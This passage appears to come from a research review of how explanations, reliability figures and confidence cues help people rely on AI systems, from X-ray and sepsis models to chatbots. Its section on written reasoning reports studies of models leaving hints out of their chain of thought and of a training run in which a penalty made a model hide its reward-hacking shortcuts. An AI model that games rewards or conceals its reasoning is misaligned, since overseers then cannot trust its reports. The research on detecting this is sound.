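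2. **Estimate the odds.** A statistical model estimates how likely each outcome is, given a person's decision and the AI's output.
3. **Value partial outputs.** As in SHAP, f(S) is the output to expect when the AI has only the features in group S. The software calculates how much an ideal reader who knows the person's decision would gain from seeing f(S), over cases where the AI's full output is the same as in the current case.
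4. **Divide the credit.** The software puts these gains into the Shapley formula in place of f(S). Each feature receives the average amount by which it raises the gain.

ILIV-SHAP combines the two approaches by using true outcomes to score features. Unlike SHAP, it would generally give different explanations in the two hospitals with identical images but different numbers of sick patients. Chen and colleagues proved that explanations can't reveal errors without knowledge of the subject, but their theorem doesn't apply to ILIV-SHAP because it covers only explanations computed from the model alone.

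ILIV-SHAP doesn't identify which features people overlooked, because it uses only their final decisions. Two features that always change the output by the same amount get the same ILIV-SHAP value, even if everyone already takes one of them into account.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP in a preregistered experiment, with a plan published beforehand. They asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant saw six features of each of 12 houses and estimated the prices without help, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants earned a larger bonus for more accurate estimates.

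The researchers relabeled two of the six features, the year of remodeling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so participants couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first AI had a much higher complementary information value, because an ideal reader could use it to reduce people's average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

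Participants saw the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values, or the prediction with SHAP values and highlights on the features that had high ILIV-SHAP values. The table shows how many percentage points their average error fell after they saw the AI's help:

| AI | Prediction alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

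With the six-feature AI, participants who saw ILIV-SHAP improved significantly more than those who saw SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). With the four-feature AI, participants who saw ILIV-SHAP improved least. The highlights may have led them to count familiar facts, such as the year of construction, twice, but the experiment didn't test this.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also report that people improved more with the more complementary AI, but the overall difference between the two AIs was not significant (p = 0.555). Without ILIV-SHAP, participants actually did slightly better with the four-feature AI. Complementary information value shows how much an AI could help, but people don't automatically get that benefit.

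The experiment had no placebo group with random highlights. But if highlighting helped regardless of what it marked, it should also have helped with the four-feature AI. A more serious gap is that no group saw error rates or confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether ILIV-SHAP is better than ordinary reliability information.

The researchers also created the complementarity themselves by disguising two features, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The experiment gave the six-feature AI information that people couldn't use, but gave people no useful information that this AI lacked. Doctors, by contrast, often know things an AI doesn't, because they can examine and talk to the patient. Guo, Wu and colleagues call for tests where either side may have private information.

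They also checked their measure against existing data on 1,088 people who received AI advice on four tasks. People improved most at identifying art, where the AI had the highest complementary information value. But they improved less on questions about income than on questions about cities, even though the AI had more to add on income. Four tasks are too few to show how well the measure predicts real gains.

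### Unused information in X-rays and deepfakes

The same measure can show what information each side lacks before anyone designs an explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to radiologists' reports and five AI models on about 12,000 chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart trouble as the true outcome. Each model contained information that the reports lacked, amounting to at least 20% of what an ideal reader could learn from the reports and all five models together. The reports also contained information that each model lacked.

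This suggests that radiologists and AI could improve on each other's work. However, software had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which may have thrown away much of what the radiologists knew. The radiologists also hadn't written the reports to predict blood tests.

The other analysis used an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes (videos altered by software). People's own judgments contained about 15% of the available information, and the AI's predictions contained about 65%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the AI.

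*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, looked for clues that people had missed. The researchers checked seven features of the videos, such as blurriness and darkness. The most useful clue that people missed was a flickering face, which the AI used better than it used any of the other six. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people use this clue only a little. The researchers suggest that explanations should draw attention to such clues. Telling people to look for flickering would also give them something they could check for themselves.

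People should not always use information that improves their predictions. In the same data, people's judgments reflected more strongly than the AI's predictions whether someone in the video had dark skin. The measure counts this information as valuable if it helps predict which videos are fake, but designers may have good reasons not to encourage people to use it.

### Attributing errors and uncertainty

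Software can also attribute an AI's errors to its features. Developers measure each error with a *loss*, such as the squared difference between a score and the outcome, and use the Shapley formula to divide the loss, instead of the output, among the features.

The X-ray with an opacity and a scanner mark scored 0.90, compared with a base value of 0.10, and the mark's SHAP value was 0.25. If the patient is healthy, the two features together raise the squared loss from 0.01 to 0.81, and the mark's share of that change is 0.295. If the patient is ill, they lower the loss from 0.81 to 0.01, and the mark's share is −0.205.

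Suppose all 80 flagged images from portable scanners are like this one. In the first hospital, 50 of the patients are healthy and 30 are ill, so the mark adds an average of 0.11 to the loss. In the second, 32 are healthy and 48 are ill, and the mark's average effect is almost zero. The loss attributions show that the mark does harm in one hospital but not the other, whereas SHAP's 0.25 is the same in both.

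*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used loss attributions to monitor a model that predicted how long procedures would take at two hospitals. As a test, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall loss, but the part of the loss due to the room 6 feature changed clearly and stayed changed. A short spike in the part due to another feature, general anaesthesia, revealed a real but temporary configuration problem at the hospital.

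*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compared loss attributions with ordinary ones on a model that predicted deaths. Hiding the features that loss attributions marked as harmful made the model more accurate. Ordinary attributions couldn't identify such features.

These explanations help developers more than users. The method described in *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) needs the true outcome for every case, so nobody can calculate the loss for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown. A doctor could still benefit from a summary of past cases, such as a note that the scanner mark has usually made the AI's scores worse.

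An AI's uncertainty can be attributed to its inputs without knowing the outcome. If the AI gives a probability p, one measure of its uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50%. On the same X-ray, the Shapley formula assigns 0.045 to the opacity and −0.045 to the mark, so the mark lowers the AI's uncertainty. A doctor who distrusts the mark should also distrust the certainty it adds. But like SHAP, this attribution is computed only from the model, so it can't show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

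Campagner and colleagues recommend explanations that tell users how reliable each output is, for instance by highlighting areas of high uncertainty.

### Features the AI doesn't see

Users with private knowledge need to know whether the AI has already taken it into account. Amin and colleagues describe two mistakes doctors can make. They may count a test result twice because they don't realize the AI has already used it, or they may follow advice that leaves out something important about the patient because they wrongly assume the AI took it into account. A list of the AI's inputs could help prevent both mistakes. For example, judges would see from such a list that COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge.

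In the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of private knowledge, a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should override it. Such cases are easy because the missing fact settles the question. The seriousness of a charge is harder to use, because a judge who knows that a risk score ignores the charge must still decide how much it should change the estimated risk. To learn that from experience, courts would have to compare past defendants who had the same score but faced different charges.

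## When conditions change after the AI was tested

A court can learn from past defendants how well its risk score performed, but the judge has to decide about someone new. The strongest objection to reliability information is that the AI's accuracy may have changed since it was measured. This can happen through *distribution shift*, a change in the cases, or in how their features relate to outcomes, after the AI was tested. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that AI systems in real use often have to advise on data unlike their test data. Their stated accuracy is then a poor guide to whether to trust them.

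### Three changes to the X-ray table

*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) lists the three traditional kinds of shift: covariate, prior probability and concept shift. Each would affect the hospital with 1,000 X-rays differently.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the hospital buys more portable scanners, so that they take 50% of the images instead of 20%. The AI is still right on 70% of portable-scanner images and 94% of fixed-scanner ones, but its overall accuracy falls from 89% to about 82%, and the share of its flags that are right falls from 70% to 53%. A doctor who knows only the old overall figures will now trust the AI too much, but one who has the figures for each type of scanner can keep using them.

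In *prior probability shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common. Suppose an outbreak ends and the disease rate among fixed-scanner patients falls from 20% to 5%. The AI still catches 81% of the sick and wrongly flags 3% of the healthy. Of 800 patients, 40 are now ill, and the AI flags about 32 of them along with about 24 healthy people. About 58% of flagged patients therefore have the disease, down from 87%, so the figures for each scanner are out of date too. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would think the AI had improved, because its accuracy on these images rises from 94% to 96%. This happens because the AI is right more often about healthy patients than sick ones, and more of the patients are now healthy.

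If the hospital knows the new disease rate, it can correct the 87% without waiting for new results. It multiplies the old odds that a flag is right by the change in the odds of disease:

(130/20) × (5/95) ÷ (20/80) = 1.37,

which is a probability of 58%. This works only while the AI's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

In *concept shift*, the same input comes to mean something different. Suppose half of the fixed-scanner patients who would have had the disease now have a new infection instead, which looks identical on an X-ray. The images haven't changed, so the AI flags the same 150 patients, but only 65 of them (43%) have the disease. A doctor who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should now reject these flags. The hospital would have to find the change by comparing flags with new diagnoses, because neither the old table nor the new images would show it.

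### Reasons that will stop working

Supporters of feature attributions can reply that an explanation may reveal a problem before it causes any errors. Suppose a hospital uses portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, so the scanner mark is evidence of disease and the AI's record is excellent. The attributions show a radiologist that the AI relies on the mark. Knowing that the hospital will soon use portable scanners for everyone, the radiologist can predict that the AI's flags will become less reliable. A table of past cases couldn't show this, because the mark was good evidence when those cases were recorded.

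This is an advantage, but it depends on the radiologist knowing what is about to change. LIME and SHAP wouldn't help with the end of an outbreak or a new infection that looks like the old disease, because neither method uses diagnoses. The advantage also depends on the attributions revealing the feature and the user recognizing it as a problem.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A *spurious cue* is a feature that goes together with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. To test whether explanations expose such cues, the researchers added their own to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays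 of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a model trained to judge bone age would learn to use the tag. The other cues were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the expected one more than 85% of the time. In the normal models, this happened less than 10% of the time. They made heatmaps with four methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. (They didn't test LIME or SHAP.) They then scored how alike the heatmaps looked, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

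| Heatmaps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against a heatmap marking only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against a heatmap marking only the tag | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Faulty model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.75 |

A user who suspects the tag is the problem can therefore look at a tagged image and see that the faulty model uses it. But the heatmaps also marked the tag when the model ignored it, so they could lead a user to reject a good model. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

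Users who don't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of those images don't reveal the fault. On their own scale, though, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for the faulty and normal models, so the fault did change the heatmaps somewhat. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues when researchers compare a faulty model with a normal one. A doctor has only one model and so can't make this comparison.

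Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings of faulty models:

| What participants saw | Without the warning | With the warning |
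|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of concepts defined in advance | 3 | 2 |

Only people who received the warning and saw the importance of predefined concepts rejected the faulty models, and that method requires someone to think of the cue first. The heatmaps may have raised some doubt, since they lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale.

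The snow that the husky classifier relied on and the word "portable" on an X-ray are both easy to see. But if an AI recognized portable-scanner images by a slight blur, a heatmap might show nothing suspicious.

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a cue can test this more directly than by reading heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their models were faulty by adding the cue to images and checking whether the answers changed. A hospital could do the same with the scanner mark.

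### How people respond to unfamiliar cases

People could partly protect themselves by relying less on an AI when a case is unlike those it learned from. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI's predictions. They should have made larger adjustments for cases unlike its training data, but they treated both kinds of case too similarly. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible predictions than the answers of people who saw only one kind.

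Warning participants about unfamiliar cases reduced their distance from the best predictions by 35% on average. Telling them when a case resembled the training data reduced it by 28%, and doing both reduced it by 49%. The messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

Training people to be critical of an AI in general has been less successful. He and colleagues asked 234 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI's answers and LIME highlights. Some first practised on eight reviews, correcting the highlights and judging whether the AI was right before seeing the correct answers. The practice made people rely on the AI less, but not more appropriately. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. The AI was right on half of the practice reviews but 80% of the later ones, so anyone who estimated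 its accuracy from the practice would have guessed too low.

After conditions change, users may wait months to learn whether the AI's answers were right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without such feedback rely on a model according to how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure of. That could easily mislead a doctor, because the X-ray AI might agree with the doctor on every obvious image and still have become unreliable on faint ones.

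### Updates that move the errors

Conditions can also change because developers improve the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developers then replace it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and may act on the wrong predictions.

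Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a *compatibility score*. Of the cases the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Halfway through the 150 rounds of their assembly-line game, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it removed some errors and introduced others, they did worse than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

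Ordinary retraining often produces new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, improved in all six comparisons, but a better AUC doesn't guarantee more right answers. The compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right, was only 0.40 to 0.76.

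Developers can reduce new errors by training the update with an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right. In these tests, a small penalty made updates more compatible and reduced performance only slightly, but high compatibility could mean a larger drop in performance.

Users need new reliability information even after a perfectly compatible update. Suppose the X-ray AI stops making 40 of its 50 false flags on portable-scanner images and otherwise stays the same, so that it is right on 930 of the 1,000 images. A doctor who keeps rejecting all portable-scanner flags is still right on only 910, because 30 of the 40 flags the AI still raises on those images are correct.

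### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases in one outside test performed better in some places than in others. Epic, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it used fixed weights. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

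*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model did poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. An attribution could have helped here, because a doctor who saw "antibiotics" among the reasons for an alert might have realized that a colleague already suspected an infection. But the doctor still wouldn't have known how often the alerts were right.

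Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It did better than the first version at every site, but its performance still varied. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

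| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. About half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right if sepsis had been as common there as at Oregon and MetroHealth's detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same.

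The researchers also excluded from these figures patients who developed sepsis during their first hour in hospital, because the model is unreliable in that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A doctor who read only that the model catches 60% of cases would overestimate the model.

Models can perform well at new sites, and Liu and colleagues cite another sepsis system that worked at a second location. But they warn that vendors usually develop such models for populations or settings that differ from the buyer's, so many buyers can't rely on the vendor's performance figures. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

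### Keeping reliability information current

Local testing gives a hospital figures for its own patients, but these can go out of date as well. How easily the hospital can notice and correct this depends on what has changed:

| Change at the X-ray hospital | What staff could notice without new diagnoses | How to correct the figures |
|---|---|---|
| More portable scanners | Portable images rise from 20% to 50% | Reweight the figures for each scanner type |
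| Disease becomes rarer among fixed-scanner patients | Flags on 800 fixed-scanner images fall from 150 to about 56 | Recalculate with the new disease rate |
| New infection that looks like the disease | Nothing | Compare the AI's outputs with new diagnoses |

Warnings about unfamiliar cases would help if the hospital bought a new kind of scanner, but they wouldn't reveal the new infection, because every image would look familiar. The hospital therefore has to keep checking some of the AI's flags and clearances against later diagnoses. If the share of correct fixed-scanner flags fell from 87% to 43%, checking 20 flags would usually reveal the drop. Reliably detecting a fall to 80% would take more than 200.

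When the checks do reveal a fall, loss attributions can help developers find the cause, as in the test with the swapped operating rooms.

Checking an AI's accuracy is harder when its alerts affect the outcomes. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted staff to do both could therefore be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. However, they say the problem has no standard solution. The opposite error can also occur. If an anaesthetist acts on a warning of low blood oxygen and prevents the drop, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

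## Language models that state their reasons and their confidence

A hospital can check an X-ray AI against later diagnoses because each output is either a flag or a clearance. But many people now take advice from *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models answer in prose and usually give reasons, so they seem to explain their own decisions without LIME or SHAP. To judge how likely an answer is to be right, a user can check how confident the wording sounds, ask again to see whether the answer changes, or find out how often the model succeeds at that kind of task.

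### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model then generates its answer from the question and these steps, so the steps can affect the answer. But no formula ties the steps to the model's inner workings the way the Shapley formula ties SHAP values to a model's scores. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's explanation describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it.

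Researchers can test how much a model's reasoning steps matter by cutting them short. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. On arithmetic and rule-following, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four questions correctly in 97.5% of groups with high reasoning effort, but in only 55.1% with low effort. On questions about pictures, the drop was only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The steps seem to matter a lot for getting arithmetic right, but they may reveal little about why a model miscounted the mugs in a photograph.

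Reasoning steps that do affect a model's answer can still leave out something important. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in a question, find the cases where it changes the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this test to two models that are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned them 39% of the time.

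More recent evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, some models learn *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn rewards without doing the task properly. In a small training run, not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

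In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Anyone who judged this model only by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. But it still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading the reasoning would have exposed many of them. One small run also can't show how often released models leave things out of their reasoning.

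Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of control over its chain of thought. Researchers discovered this only after Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

Other models may do part of their reasoning without words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If so, the model's written steps could all be accurate and still omit much of what determined the answer.

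### Showing people the AI's reasoning

Even a faithful account of the AI's reasoning could lead people to neglect their own private knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 752 online participants. Acting as hiring managers, they learned from ten past decisions and predicted whether each of 40 candidates should be hired, once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

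For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, another also saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

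| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra rating | Gain in accuracy with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group used the extra rating, but those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often and gained less accuracy. The reasoning contained nothing about personality fit, so it gave them no good reason to agree more. Brief and extensive reasoning raised agreement by almost the same amount.

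The loss of two or three points probably overstates the harm. The researchers measured each group's gain from its own score on the first 20 candidates, where the AI was the better judge, and they report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy there. A group that starts with a higher score shows a smaller gain, even if its final score is the same. Still, the experiment is good evidence that reasoning persuades people even when they know the AI lacks something important. It doesn't show whether professionals would respond the same way, since the task was artificial and followed a simple formula.

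### Reasons and sources that users can check

Written reasons can also help people catch mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that in 42 of 132 cases where models made a mistake on a simple text procedure, the response worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Anyone who read the reasoning could have corrected the answer. Most of the 132 mistakes came from the smallest models.

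Kim and colleagues tested whether ordinary users benefit from such clues. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. The chatbot's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right |
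|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which explains why participants without help found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which fits the idea that explanations help when they let users verify an answer.

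But the best choice also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, about 72% of final answers would have been right with explanations, 69% with sources and 63% with neither. Explanations would have done best because they persuaded people.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. The chatbot wrongly answered a question about whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and a participant noticed that the population figures in its explanation implied a share closer to half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

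Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When the chatbot was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. People who open sources may be more careful anyway. Even they usually kept the wrong answer. The links in this experiment were all real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of chatbots' sources.

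### What the model's confidence is and what users think it is

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scale them to add up to 1. For a question with a short answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". They can then check whether these probabilities are calibrated.

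Chatbot users rarely see the model's internal probabilities. They can ask the model how sure it is, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that its answers to this question are less accurate than those probabilities. Usually, users have to judge how sure the model is from the wording of its answer.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They took questions from across the range of model confidence, so that participants saw many doubtful answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how well the models' probabilities and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC (guessing would give 0.5):

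| Model and questions | Model's internal probability | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the users. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The models were overconfident on these questions too, but less so.

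In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants trusted an answer more when it began with "I am sure" than when it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with messages of about nine words that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

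The researchers then kept only the responses where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This simulation used existing responses and didn't test a working chatbot. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

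The three models are old, so the size of the gap may have changed. Doubt in an answer is still hard to interpret, because different companies' models express it at different rates. Kelly and colleagues found that when models failed, Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A user can't tell from these rates how much to trust a hesitant answer, because the researchers didn't count how often the models hesitated when they were right.

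### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, a user might reasonably trust it more than if the answers were evenly split. Anyone can check this by repeating the question, without access to the model's internal probabilities. Comparing longer answers also requires deciding which ones mean the same thing.

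*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much repetition can reveal. The researchers asked each question six times and calculated how often a model would succeed on every one of *k* tries. If it was right *c* times out of six, that chance is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(6, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six is right 83% of the time on a single try, but on all of four tries only 5/15, or 33%, of the time. The strictest measure requires a model to answer four similar questions correctly four times each.

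| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries on four similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, often gets a question right on one try and wrong on another, so asking again would expose many of its errors. But GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries and would be wrong on all four tries for 2.1% of questions. Asking it again would expose very few of its errors unless its wrong answers differed from one another. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

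Asking a different model may not help much, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on one question, while the 18 models made only 11 errors in total on the other three.

These error rates are higher than users should expect on simple questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and counted refusals as failures.

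### Why people misjudge where a model will succeed

Users see a model succeed or fail on a few questions and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the *human generalization function*. They collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks and found that people generalize in consistent ways that software can predict. But language models don't always perform the way people expect. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can even do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because its successes lead them to trust it on questions it gets wrong.

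The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest why ordinary expectations fail. People assume that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve an easy one, but people and models find different things hard:

| Kind of question | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|
| Math and rule-following | 76% | 98% |
| Pictures | 84% | 83% |

The researchers tested people on a larger set of questions than the models, so only the order of the two rows is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had much more trouble counting objects, which most people found easy.

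People also expect someone who can answer one question to answer similar ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly on all four tries. If its failures on similar questions were unrelated, it would meet that standard on every question in a group of four similar ones 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴). It actually did so 80.5% of the time, so failing one question was only a weak sign that it would fail the similar ones. A user who tests a model on one example before trusting it with the rest therefore learns less than they might think.

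### Tasks with no fixed set of outcomes

Published success rates could correct these expectations, but they are harder to produce for a language model than for the X-ray AI. The X-ray table needs only four counts, but a treatment plan written in prose can be partly right. It might name the right drug, give the wrong dose and leave out a warning. Counting it as right or wrong would hide most of what a doctor needs to know, and a single confidence figure wouldn't show which part was doubtful. Kim and colleagues mention studies that highlighted the uncertain parts of an answer, and some kinds of highlighting helped people rely on models more appropriately.

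Researchers usually avoid the problem by asking questions with definite answers. Even then, someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Steyvers and colleagues found that a language model and human graders agreed on 97% of short trivia answers. Judging what is wrong with an answer is less certain. When Kelly and colleagues had two language models examine the same failed answers, the models agreed on the main cause 84% of the time. One judged 40% of the answers to be near misses and the other 32%.

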